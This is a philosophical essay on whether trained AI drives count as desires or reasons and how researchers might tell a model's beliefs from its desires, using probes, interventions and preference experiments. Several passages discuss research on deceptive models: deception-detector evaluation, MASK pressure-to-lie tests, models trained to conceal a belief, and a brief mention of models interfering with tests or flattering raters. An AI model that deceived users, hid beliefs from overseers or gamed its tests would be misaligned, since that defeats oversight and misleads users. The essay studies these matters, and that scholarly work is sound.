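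For Williams, a motive gives a reason only if it does not depend on a false belief and would survive sound deliberation. If a planner avoids the question because it wrongly predicts that the poet will be distressed, its motive gives it no reason to do so. It is hard to make sense of this test for a bare policy, because there is no fact about what the policy would choose after imagining the outcome properly.

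Sobel's argument from matters of taste requires enjoyment, so, like Chang's view, it does not show that a system that feels nothing has reasons to act on its desires. A related question is whether such a system would be better off for getting what it wants. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* points out that many philosophers who think people are better off when their desires are satisfied exclude certain compulsions from the desires that count. If only desires connected with conscious experience are genuine, the system could want many things without being better off for getting them.

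Other desire-based views require more of the agent. Street would ask whether the model values avoiding the question or merely tends to avoid it. On Smith's view, a planner that could not understand that it was open to criticism would, like Uma, have a motive but no normative reason. Darwall gives weight to an adult's dislike of broccoli but not to a one-year-old's, and it would be surprising if a trained drive had more weight than the child's.

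A value-based theorist says that the drive gives the model no reason, however training produced it, but she can still hold that the model has other reasons. If honest criticism would help the poet, anyone able to respond to that fact has a reason to answer the second question, and the drive only makes the model less likely to answer it. Gregory would agree about the justification, but would add that the drive makes the choice *rational* only if the drive includes a belief that there is a reason to avoid disappointing people.

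Butlin's account of goals provides standards for judging whether a trained system is doing well or badly, but these standards are not normative reasons. He compares learning to natural selection. The heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped helped earlier animals to survive. Features of a trained network likewise have the function of producing the results that caused training to preserve them, and a system that learns from the results of its own actions also has goals. But a heart can pump badly without having any reason to pump, and Butlin himself uses "norm" for any standard of success that is not arbitrary. A system with the goal of flattering people succeeds by this standard when it flatters them. Whether it has a normative reason to flatter them is a separate question, which Butlin doesn't answer by claiming that planners act on facts that favour their actions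 "given their goals".

The remaining view is Stampe's. If choosing the easy question seems good to the model, and if such seemings have authority, then the model has some justification for choosing it. On this view, the origin of the drive matters because it may show that the seeming is unreliable.

### The argument from a flawed reward

A debunking argument is an attempt to discredit a desire or belief by explaining where it came from. One such argument against trained drives goes as follows.

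1. Training strengthened the drive because acting on it earned reward.
2. The reward measured something other than value, such as whether raters approved.
3. So the model would have the drive whether or not what it favours is good.
4. So the drive is no sign that what it favours is good, and it has no authority.

The argument is aimed at the evidential reading of Stampe, on which a desire has authority only as a sign of value. It does not affect Mark Schroeder's view, because he never thought that a desire gives a reason in that way. A value-based theorist may accept the conclusion but does not need it.

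One reply is that evolution, like training, did not select human desires for their value. Natural selection preserved whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants. Byrnes, who describes people as learners much like Dedra, says evolution produced both the brain's reward functions and its learning algorithms. If a drive lacks authority because the process that produced it did not select for value, then hunger and affection for one's children lack authority too. Sharon Street, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), uses a similar thought to argue that value cannot be independent of our attitudes, because otherwise it would be an extraordinary coincidence that evolution had led us to value the right things.

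Shaw would answer that the coincidence is not so extraordinary for hunger and thirst, since what helps an animal survive is usually good for it too. Nothing guarantees a similar overlap for a language model. It did not have to get anything good for itself to earn reward, and it is not clear that anything is good or bad for it. Training has an advantage over evolution, however, because developers choose rewards for a purpose, and at least sometimes that purpose is someone's good. If the reward depends on whether a calculation is correct, a drive towards correct calculations follows something worth having, though it benefits users more than the model.

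The evolution reply defeats the debunking argument as it stands, because step 3 does not follow from step 2. A reward can measure something other than value and still correlate with it, as having descendants correlates with staying alive. To debunk a particular drive, one must show that the reward and the value diverge in the cases where the drive operates. This is easy to show for the drive to avoid unwelcome questions if, as Wang and colleagues suspect, that drive came from raters who liked pleasant answers. Such raters would have strengthened it most where an honest answer was useful but disappointing. Showing the same for a drive to write programs that run is much harder, unless the model has learned to interfere with the tests.

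On the default reading of Stampe, even a successful debunking argument takes away a seeming's authority only for an agent who knows about the argument. A model that has no information about its own training would be like someone who has never heard of the Müller-Lyer illusion. A model that has read about its training would be more like the patient who knows that his urge to gamble comes from his tablets. But a debunking story can also be wrong. Huck had been taught to distrust the response that was right. Similarly, if developers told a model that its reluctance to deceive was a mere product of training, they would be giving it a poor reason to ignore that reluctance, because all of its tendencies, including its tendency to believe its developers, are products of training.

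### Machines that respond to reasons for ends

If what matters is whether an end is worth pursuing, developers might try to build machines that can assess this themselves. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) propose that machines should respond to normative reasons for adopting ends, as well as find efficient means to ends they already have.

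Wright and Sparks start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism of the usual approach, in which developers specify an objective and the machine pursues it. If the objective is badly specified, the machine could do harm by achieving it, just as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he asked for. Russell proposes that the machine should instead try to find out what people want and remain uncertain about it, so that it has an incentive to ask before acting and to let people switch it off. Wright and Sparks think this is better but still inadequate, because people can want things that are pointless or bad. They say that a machine that efficiently pursued a pointless end would not really be intelligent, even if everyone wanted that end. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also rejects treating human preferences as the basic source of what an AI system ought to do.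 In a companion paper, Sparks and Wright (2023) propose Aristotle's account of rational agency as a model for designers.

The proposal assumes that there are normative reasons to adopt one end rather than another. A Humean would say that a machine can find such reasons only by starting from something it already wants, so its developers would still have to choose some basic desires for it. Wright and Sparks could accept that a machine starts this way but deny that its first desires determine what it has reason to do. A child also begins with desires she did not choose, and can later see that some are not worth acting on.

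Developers would have to train this ability, and it would be hard to tell whether they had succeeded. If they reward a model for sound judgements about which ends are worthwhile, they strengthen whatever produces judgements that raters find sound. That might be sensitivity to reasons or only a drive to say what raters agree with, and both could earn the same reward. To distinguish them, developers would need cases where the reasons support different ends from the ones raters favour, and they would have to know which ends the reasons support.

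## Telling beliefs from desires in an AI system

A single choice is as hard to interpret as a model's judgements about ends, because it depends on both what the agent believes and what it wants. Suppose an agent knows there is a prize behind one of two doors, has to open one, and opens the left. It may want the prize and think it is probably on the left, or it may want to avoid the prize and think it is probably on the right.

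We can compare these explanations using the expected value of opening a door, which is the probability the agent gives to finding the prize there multiplied by the value it puts on the prize.

| Probability that the prize is on the left | Value of the prize | Expected value of left door | Expected value of right door | Left door's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.8 |
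| 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 | −1.4 | 0.8 |

All four agents prefer the left door by the same amount, so watching them repeatedly would not help distinguish them, even if they sometimes made mistakes. If they turned expected values into probabilities as the two-action policy did with its scores, each would open the left door about 69 per cent of the time.

An observer can learn more by changing the situation. If the agents can also walk away, and doing so is worth 0 to them, those that want the prize will still open the left door. The others will walk away, because both doors have negative value to them. But if the agent in the second row dislikes being idle, so that walking away is worth −0.5 to it, it will open the left door too. Glass doors might also help, since an agent that sees the prize behind the right door and still opens the left one presumably doesn't want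 the prize, provided it believes what it sees.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Such assumptions are usually harmless when the agent is a person. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann concluded that an observer can't replace these assumptions with a preference for the simplest explanation, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can express. They divided an agent into a reward, which scores outcomes, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any false beliefs or bad habits.

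Even an observer who knew what the agent would do in every situation could not find its preferences by looking for the shortest explanation, because some absurd explanations are about as short as any that fit. One is that the agent is perfectly rational and wants only to behave as it does. Another is that it wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. A third reverses every reward in the perfectly rational explanation and makes the planner choose the worst option instead of the best, which makes the program only slightly longer. In the two-door case, such an agent could be 90 per cent sure that the prize is on the left, value the prize at −1, and open the left door because that is the worse choice.

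Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer must add assumptions about how preferences lead to behaviour, and that the behaviour itself cannot supply them. Abel, Barreto and colleagues go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), arguing that whether a system is meaningfully pursuing a goal depends on the observer's arbitrary choice of principle. A broken thermostat that always gives the same setting can count as aiming at that setting, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour.

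"Arbitrary" seems too strong. A working thermostat changes its output when someone opens a window and a broken one does not, which is a good reason to ascribe the goal of keeping the room warm only to the working one. Abel and colleagues mention explanatory power as a possible principle and acknowledge that intervening can reduce the ambiguity. The 2018 result shows that an observer needs some assumptions, but not that all assumptions are equally good.

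*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes belief, desire and action as a triad in which knowing two usually lets us predict the third. With animals, we usually start from the desire. A hungry dog wants food, so if it runs to the kitchen, we infer that it believes there is food there. Nobody knows which desires a language model has, if any, so we have to infer both its beliefs and its desires from its actions.

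Smith and colleagues give a verbal version of the two-door problem. A user asks a multiple-choice question about a virus and says that the right answer would let him build a biological weapon, while a wrong one would stop him. He demands a single letter in reply. If a model gives the wrong letter, it may be mistaken and trying to help, or it may know the answer and want to mislead him. When Smith and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3, a Google model, it often gave a wrong letter and then said it was trying to frustrate his plan, which a model trying to deceive him would be unlikely to do. They suggest that the model was compromising between refusing to help and obeying the instruction to give a letter, though they admit that it might have been trying to deceive him and failed to suppress its usual disclaimer.

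### Explaining behaviour well

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), say that a good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. It is easy to say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, but we have no independent way to tell when the apple wants this. If we say that a woman buys coffee because she wants some, we can predict that she will stop after a few cups and may want more tomorrow.

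If we tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may say that Lu teaches students and reads French. It is much easier to predict what the model will say next if we suppose that it *believes* Lu is a professor. We could in principle explain its answers by its training data and billions of parameters, but nobody could use that explanation to make predictions. Supposing beliefs can help even when the model invents a detail. If it makes up a post for Lu at Harvard, we can expect it to put her office in Cambridge.

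These predictions also assume a desire. We can predict the model's answer from its belief about Lu only if it wants to answer truthfully, or at least tends to. An interpretationist therefore has to judge a belief and a desire together, by how well the pair predicts behaviour across many situations. If two pairs predicted behaviour equally well in every possible situation, she would have no grounds for saying that the agent had one rather than the other.

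Smith and colleagues, who use interpretationism as a practical guide, accept this kind of indeterminacy. For example, a man who says he left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Indeterminacy is harder to accept when the question is whether an agent wants a prize or dreads it. But explanations that differ this much rarely predict the same behavior in every situation. If the agent could walk away, we would expect it to leave if it dreaded the prize and stay if it wanted it.

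In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) holds that when beliefs and desires explain a system's behavior well, this is evidence that the system has them, but it is not what having them consists in. The success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists, and he thinks the same holds for agency. On his view, the agent could therefore want the prize even if no observer could establish that it does. He argues that an AI system has free will if it is an agent with beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through its mental states.

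According to List, a mental state controls an action if the agent would not have acted without the state and would act the same way with it in similar circumstances. This test distinguishes actions from reflexes but not beliefs from desires, because both can pass it. The first agent in the table, for example, would have had no reason to prefer the left door without its belief about where the prize was, or without its desire for the prize.

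### Roles and internal representations

Another approach is to find the states inside the system that function as beliefs and desires. This is easiest for a language agent, a program that gives a language model a memory and uses the model to make plans. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses the agents that Park and colleagues created in 2023 for Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent has a file of English sentences. The program passes the relevant ones to the language model, which writes a plan for the day, and the agent acts on that plan.

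Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a sentence stating a fact in an agent's file works as a belief, while a sentence beginning "You desire that" works as a desire. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and went round the town inviting people and asking what they would like to do. They conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires on most theories, including Jerry Fodor's, which requires that these states have meaning and cause behaviour roughly as common sense expects.

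We could apparently tell this agent's beliefs from its desires by reading its file. We could also delete the sentence about the party and see whether the agent stops sending invitations. But the language model that reads the file also has trained tendencies. If the file lists a desire to give honest criticism but the model keeps doing other things, something besides the listed desires is influencing the agent.

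Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Heathwood's distinction between being genuinely attracted to something and merely being disposed to pursue it. They consider the possibility that an agent is genuinely attracted to something only when its disposition to pursue it comes from reasoning towards its basic goals. The tendency to avoid criticism would then be more like a rote habit. But if a developer added "You desire that nobody be disappointed" to the file, almost the same behaviour would count as attraction. That seems too easy a way to create an attraction, unless the new sentence also makes the agent look for other ways to spare people disappointment.

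A chatbot usually has no file that lists its goals, so researchers have to look for beliefs and desires in its activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers then trained a probe, a small separate program, to read the board from the network's activations. The probe identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

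Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have desires. Slight changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, and a system this unstable may not be pursuing any goal.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for counting an internal representation as belief-like. It should be accurate where we would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that the model does not treat both a sentence and its negation as true. It should be uniform, working the same way across different subjects. Finally, the model should use it to produce its output. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Herrmann and Levinstein found the evidence about whether current models have beliefs inconclusive.

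These conditions fit a representation of where the prize is, but a desire for the prize, like the shopping list in Gregory's discussion, need not match the facts. If the agent sees someone move the prize, its belief about the location should change while its desire stays the same. But a belief that the prize is *good* would also stay the same, so moving the prize does not distinguish that belief from a desire.

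### The sceptical case

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models lack these intentions. In their example, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what the object is and takes her to mean the sports equipment. Most people would still say that she has said something false, which suggests that her intention rather than the audience's interpretation determines what she said.

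Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that intentions are needed to fix the meaning of all words, not just ambiguous ones, because any string of sounds could have meant something else. They deny that language models have such intentions, partly because a network trained only on text has no information about the things that words stand for. If they are right, a model that produces the sentence "I value honesty" has not said anything, so the sentence could not conflict with the model's choices in the way the smoker's sincere statement conflicts with hers.

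The claim about text is open to challenge. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that cats cause people to write about cats, so there is a causal chain from cats to a model's activations. They also cite Dennis Stampe's example of a barometer, which represents a coming storm even though the storm does not cause the reading. A fall in air pressure causes both. Many recent models also process images, so they do not depend only on text.

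Lederman and Mahowald also link meaning with intention but draw a different conclusion. They allow that most of a model's text could inherit its meaning from human writing, much as a photocopy inherits its meaning from the original, even if the model has no intentions. But a model can also invent a name, such as "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre in a story. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires intending to refer to someone, so they take the new name's apparent meaning as some evidence that the model has intentions. A sceptic will say that the name has no meaning.

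The two sides probably cannot settle this without first agreeing on whether the model has intentions. But the sceptical argument mainly concerns the attitudes needed for language. A cat stalking a bird does not intend to communicate anything, but it may still want the bird. So even if the sceptics are right about what models say, a trained drive could still be a desire.

### Context, role-play and what has the attitudes

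A model's apparent beliefs may not survive a change of conversation, as people's beliefs usually do. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, a Google model, in its opening instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen, and they found it very difficult to make it stop. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, so they suggest that the plain instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake, not a lie. "You are Qwen" may also simply be a stronger instruction to keep up an act than "Pretend you are Qwen".

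The result was different for MASK, a set of tests that put models under pressure to lie. In one test, a model plays a secret agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and steady voice, then assured him that everything was secure. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone, since it seemed to be writing fiction. When the researchers told models they could stop role-playing and asked them about themselves, the models almost always dropped the character.

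Larger and newer models also tended to judge that most MASK instructions were unlike those they would get in real use. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. But a model may not consider whether a scene is realistic until someone asks, so these answers do not show what it "thought" while playing the agent.

In role-play, a model imitates desires as well as beliefs. In the White House scene, the secret agent wants to hide the breach, but the model may have no such desire, just as an actor playing Othello doesn't want to kill anyone. The problem is worse for models that only converse, because we can often check what a person says against what he does, but these models do almost nothing besides speak. Smith and colleagues therefore hope for better evidence from models that use tools, whose actions can contradict what they say.

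Goldstein and Levinstein offer two responses to the instability of language models. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the model may have a single stable goal across all conversations, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes. Its statements could therefore change because its beliefs change, or because it wants to please the user while its beliefs stay the same. As in the two-door problem, either explanation fits the behavior, and choosing between them now also depends on whether we take the agent to be a single conversation or the model across all of them.

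The agent in an AI system could be the network, a conversation or the character in the conversation. List says that the agent is the whole system that the computer implements, not the physical device, just as a person has free will and her brain does not. That excludes the hardware but leaves all three candidates open, because one network can take part in thousands of conversations at once and play a different character in each. Abel and colleagues argue that the boundary of an agent also depends on the observer's choices. For example, when a person feels her way with a stick, an observer could count the stick as part of the agent or as part of her surroundings.

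Whether a drive belongs to the network or to a character it plays could depend on how widely the drive operates. Suppose a model avoids telling poets that their work is bad. If it still does so when instructed to play a merciless critic, the drive probably belongs to the network, or at least to something that many characters share. If the reluctance disappears, it probably belonged to the helpful assistant the model had been playing. Butlin's suggestion that a model's evaluations come from modelling characters fits better with the reluctance disappearing. But one network could contain drives of both kinds, so researchers would have to consider each drive separately.

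### What interpretability can add

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that they should try to describe a system's workings in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. One goal, which he calls thought logging, is to keep a continuing record of all of a system's relevant attitudes. The log would have to include the kind of attitude as well as its content, because an agent could believe, hope or fear that the prize is on the left.

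In the two-door case, reliably reading even one attitude would help. Suppose a probe shows that the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the prize being on the left. The left door's advantage is then the prize's value multiplied by 0.8 (2 × 0.9 − 1). If the advantage is 0.8, the value must be +1. If the probe shows 0.1 instead, the multiplier is −0.8, so the same advantage means the value must be −1.

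This calculation assumes that the agent chooses the better option, so it does not rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's agent that dislikes the prize and always chooses the worst option. But if that agent pursued the prize in every situation, and nothing else about it suggested that it disliked prizes, it would be hard to say what its dislike consisted of. An action-based theorist would say that it wanted the prize.

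A probe can also find information that the network never uses. In their 2024 preprint, Goldstein and Levinstein explain how this could have happened with Othello-GPT. The network might have stored only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules well enough to work out the board. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers edit its activations. If they change a square from black to white in the activations, and the network then predicts moves that fit the altered board, it was probably using that representation.

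In other cases, a drive may have no single internal representation. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. The program may find each of these moves through a fresh search, with no internal state that represents discovered attacks. A language model's drive could likewise be a regularity in its choices with no common internal cause.

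They also discuss models that Cywiński and colleagues trained in 2025 to act on a belief, such as one about the user's gender, without revealing it. Researchers know what such a model is supposed to believe because they trained it to, but it is harder to check that the training worked when the model will not state the belief. The same technique might let researchers train a known desire into one model and a known belief into another, then test whether their methods can tell the two apart.

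### What a representation of "good" might be doing

Suppose a probe finds a pattern of activations that is strong whenever a model processes a description of something good. The pattern might just mark cheerful words, or things the user is likely to approve of. Even if it represents goodness, it could work as a belief that something is good, as a seeming of the kind Stampe described, or as a desire. A probe alone can't tell these three apart, because each could be strong for the same things.

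Researchers could better distinguish beliefs from desires by changing the pattern. They might offer a model two equally dull documents, A and B, and let it open one. They would strengthen the pattern whenever the model considers document A, then record how the model rates the documents and which it opens. In some trials, they would also swap the buttons that open A and B and tell the model about the swap. In other trials, they would leave the pattern alone, wait until it was naturally strong for some document, and then give the model good evidence that the document was worthless. These trials have to be separate because the pattern cannot fade while researchers are strengthening it.

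| If the pattern works as | Effect of strengthening it for A | After the buttons swap | After evidence that the document is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief | The model rates A higher and recommends it to others | Any preference for A follows A to its new button | The pattern fades and the rating falls |
| A seeming | The model tends to rate A higher unless it has grounds for distrust | Any preference for A follows A to its new button | The rating falls but the pattern remains |
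| A desire that involves neither | The model opens A more often without rating it higher | It presses A's new button | The choice continues although the rating is low |
| A habit | The model presses the same button more often | It goes on pressing the old button | The pressing continues until further training changes it |

Real results would probably be less tidy, and some philosophers would expect certain rows to coincide. Gregory holds that a desire is a belief about reasons, so he would expect a desire to affect both the model's choices and its judgements about what there is reason to do. On Stampe's view, a pattern that stayed strong after the model saw the evidence and still drew it to the document could be both a seeming and a desire. Finding such a pattern would show that one state can play both roles in a language model, but not that human desires work the same way.

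*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test that researchers could use to find out what a desire is for. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if a different action would be just as good for it were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so if they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. A model that avoids judging a bad poem may be trying to spare the poet's feelings. If so, it should be as willing to judge the poem as to discuss its metre once researchers convince it that the poet will never see the answer. If it still avoids judging the poem, it either has another aim or is acting from habit.

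Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own picture of the world, but only if the agent reliably makes the best choice and changes its behaviour only when it has something to gain. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot establish such assumptions. Measuring the model's activations gives researchers some independent evidence. A probe could show whether the model had accepted that the poet would never see the answer, so researchers would not mistake a failure to believe this for a lack of concern for the poet.

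Strengthening a pattern can also put a network into a state it would never reach by itself, so researchers may learn little about its ordinary choices from how it behaves there. They should therefore also weaken the pattern in cases where the model already shows the drive. If weakening the pattern for the question about metre made the model readier to judge the poem, while its ratings of the two questions stayed the same, the pattern would be acting more like a desire than a belief. If the ratings changed as well, and the model cited them when it advised someone else which question to answer, the belief would be the better explanation.

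## What language models say they value and what they choose

Researchers have mostly studied the preferences of language models by asking a model what it values or giving it a choice, without changing its activations. There are at least four ways to understand a mismatch between a model's statements and its choices. The table applies them to the model that ranks honesty first but avoids questions with unwelcome honest answers.

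| Reading | The statement | The choice | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Expresses a sincere belief that honesty matters most | Comes from a desire that goes against this belief | The ranking stays the same however researchers ask for it, and the model takes trouble to avoid the question |
| Empty statement | Expresses no belief, or hides one | Could come from anything | The ranking changes with the wording, or disappears when the model may decline to give one |
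| Hidden belief | Leaves out something the model believes | Comes from that belief, for instance that kindness matters more | The model shows the same priority when it advises someone else |
| No desire | Could be sincere | Comes from a habit or from the layout of the prompt | The choice changes with details that have nothing to do with the options |

More than one reading can be true of the same model, since an empty statement can accompany either a habit or a real desire.

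### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote A or B on the first line of its reply and then began the task it had picked, which is why Wang and colleagues call the results revealed preferences.

In economics, this arrangement gives people a motive to choose honestly, because someone who pretends to like opera then has to attend one. It gives a model the same motive only if the model cares which task it does, and the experiment was partly meant to find out whether it does. When the choice was between questions, the prompt also asked which one the model would "prefer to answer", so the letter it wrote was also a kind of statement about its preferences. But the choice did have the consequence it seemed to have, unlike a choice in a hypothetical trolley problem.

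The scoring method, called the Bradley–Terry model, also serves to rank players from the results of their games. Every option gets a score, and a computer finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. On the Elo scale, the chance that a model picks the option listed first is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the first option's score, minus the second option's score, plus a number for the model's tendency to favour whatever comes first.

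In the experiment on tedium, models chose between a short version of a job and one twice as long. Three jobs were tedious: converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. Three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. A model that simply disliked long answers would choose the short version of both kinds of job. Wang and colleagues therefore compared jobs that required equal amounts of writing, and found that models usually chose the short version more often when the job was tedious. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models. The correlation between the difference and a general index of ability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among the nine that never do, which could easily be due to chance in a group that small.

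The tedious jobs, unlike the creative ones, also have right answers. A model can make more mistakes in a list of 160 temperatures than in a list of 80, whereas a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. A model that cared only about accuracy might therefore avoid the longer list even if it had no aversion to tedium, and its choice would agree with the values that assistants usually say they hold. Testing models on a tedious job with no right answers, such as making up hundreds of serial numbers, would help show whether they are avoiding tedium or errors.

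For the experiment on "leisure", Wang and colleagues first let each of 20 models write 20 essays on anything it liked. A language model classed 336 of the 400 essays as contemplative, and memory and attention were the most common themes. A language model then used essays like these to infer questions that might have prompted them, in the style of the website Quora. The researchers tested the models' preferences among 20 of these questions and 180 that people had asked. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all other kinds, often by hundreds of points. Requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem came next, while requests for recommendations and ethical judgements scored badly with all 20 models.

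Answering a question about silence is the same sort of activity for a model as answering one about a broken printer, so the word "leisure" can mislead here. The result means that models pick questions whose answers resemble what they write when nobody gives them a subject. They may want to write such things, or training may have made this kind of text especially probable in both situations. Another part of the study counts somewhat against a general desire to contemplate. When the models had free time with a computer terminal and web access, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Their tastes seem to depend on the situation.

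The aversion to unwelcome answers is harder to explain in this way. Wang and colleagues measured it using 514 questions labelled for 15 features, and estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. A high chance that the honest answer would be unwelcome lowered a question's score by 310 points. Explicit obscenity lowered it by 463, and a chance to be very helpful raised it by 204. Models also tended to prefer questions from people who sounded distressed, so they were not just avoiding unhappy subjects.

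The experiment has no statements of value to compare with these choices, though, so it cannot establish a conflict. If asked about bad poetry, these models might say that they would rather not hurt the poet. Their avoidance would then express a belief about kindness that they state openly.

### Position and labels

The order of the options strongly influenced some models. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever question came first by 483 points. A model with that bias and the average aversion to unwelcome questions would pick the unwelcome question 73 per cent of the time when it came first, but 1 per cent when it came second. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and estimated the bias separately, which should remove its effect from the scores if it is about equally strong for every pair. On the questions, models that reasoned before answering had an average bias of 94 points, compared with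 230 for the others.

Position bias is a clear example of a preference that is not a desire, since nothing suggests that Llama wants the first question answered. The aversion to unwelcome questions is different because it persists when the question changes position. It therefore can't be just a habit of writing "A", though it could still be a habit of avoiding certain topics or phrases.

Each model labelled which questions had unwelcome answers, and the labels often differed. Two models gave a question the same label 73 per cent of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.57, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Wang and colleagues replaced each model's own labels with the most common label for each question, the overall pattern remained, but the new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.64.

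The largest differences concerned obscene and unwelcome questions. A model strongly avoided questions it had labelled obscene or unwelcome, even when other models had labelled them differently. Wang and colleagues think this strengthens their result. It would if the model avoids a question because it interprets it that way, which would be more like a desire than a reflex. But the same evidence would appear if whatever makes a model avoid a question also makes it more likely to give the question one of those labels. Labels from people would be a better check, because people have no part in the model's choice.

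### Preferences that developers did not aim for

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, and customers will pay for it. Developers also train models intensively to write code, yet the models would rather discuss abstract subjects than fix a computer. There is also no obvious reason why training would make a model avoid real estate work, which ranked near the bottom among occupations.

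This argument makes it likely that developers did not intend the preferences, but it does not show that training had no part in them. A model in training usually receives one task at a time. Rewarding it for sorting a list well makes it better at sorting, but it gets no reward for choosing to sort when it could do something else. The model may have learned its attitude to sorting from the many people who complain online about boring work. In that case, it could be imitating someone who finds the job dull, as a model playing a character does, without itself wanting to avoid the job.

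Models may have similar preferences because they learned them from shared text. For a typical pair of models, the rankings of question types correlated at 0.79, although different companies had trained most of the models. The correlation was lower for rankings of occupations, at 0.53. The more capable models tended to resemble each other. Wang and colleagues think this may be because of differences in training, or because some preferences appear only in more capable models.

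### Coherent answers

Wang and colleagues built on *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to compare pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. For each pair, the model had to say which state of the world it would prefer, replying only "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues asked every question in both orders and then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers a first outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

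If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Wang and colleagues found a similar trend when models chose between questions and then answered them. For occupational tasks, however, the trend became too weak to distinguish from chance once the researchers excluded the models with strong position biases.

Such coherent answers are very unlikely to be noise. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", but we cannot tell from coherence alone whether these consist of beliefs or desires. A person who ranked 500 outcomes by how good she believed them to be would also avoid cycles, even if she had no desire to bring any of them about. A skilled actor playing a role could also keep the rankings consistent.

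Testing whether a model works to get what it ranks highly would be more informative. Wang and colleagues mention that Zhou and Ackerman tried in 2026 to use models' preferences as incentives for better work, with no reliable effect. The rats that wanted to touch an electrified rod climbed over a barrier to reach it. A model that will not work harder for an outcome it says it prefers shows no comparable sign of wanting it, and its ranking looks more like a judgement or an empty statement. But the models may have doubted that the reward would arrive, or may already have been doing their best.

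### Questionnaires and imagined situations

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) directly compared models' general statements of value with their choices in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health or religion. In each setting, models rated how far they agreed with each of 56 values. Separately, they chose between two actions, one written to express the value and the other to reject it. For health in Nigeria, for example, GPT-4o-mini rejected social power as a value but chose the action that expressed it.

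Shen and colleagues measured agreement between the models' stated values and their choices with the F1 score, on which 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.564 overall and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.179. These scores look worse than they are, because an F1 score can be low even with few mismatches if one answer is much more common than the other. GPT-4o-mini's statement and choice differed in 1,144 cases, only 15 per cent of the total.

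Some of those mismatches may arise because an action meant to express one value can also serve another. For example, one action meant to express social power is deciding which doctor one's family should see and making sure that everyone follows the advice. A model could choose this out of concern for the family's health while sincerely rejecting power over others. This is a version of the hidden-belief reading in which the belief went unstated only because nobody asked the model about the other values the action might serve.

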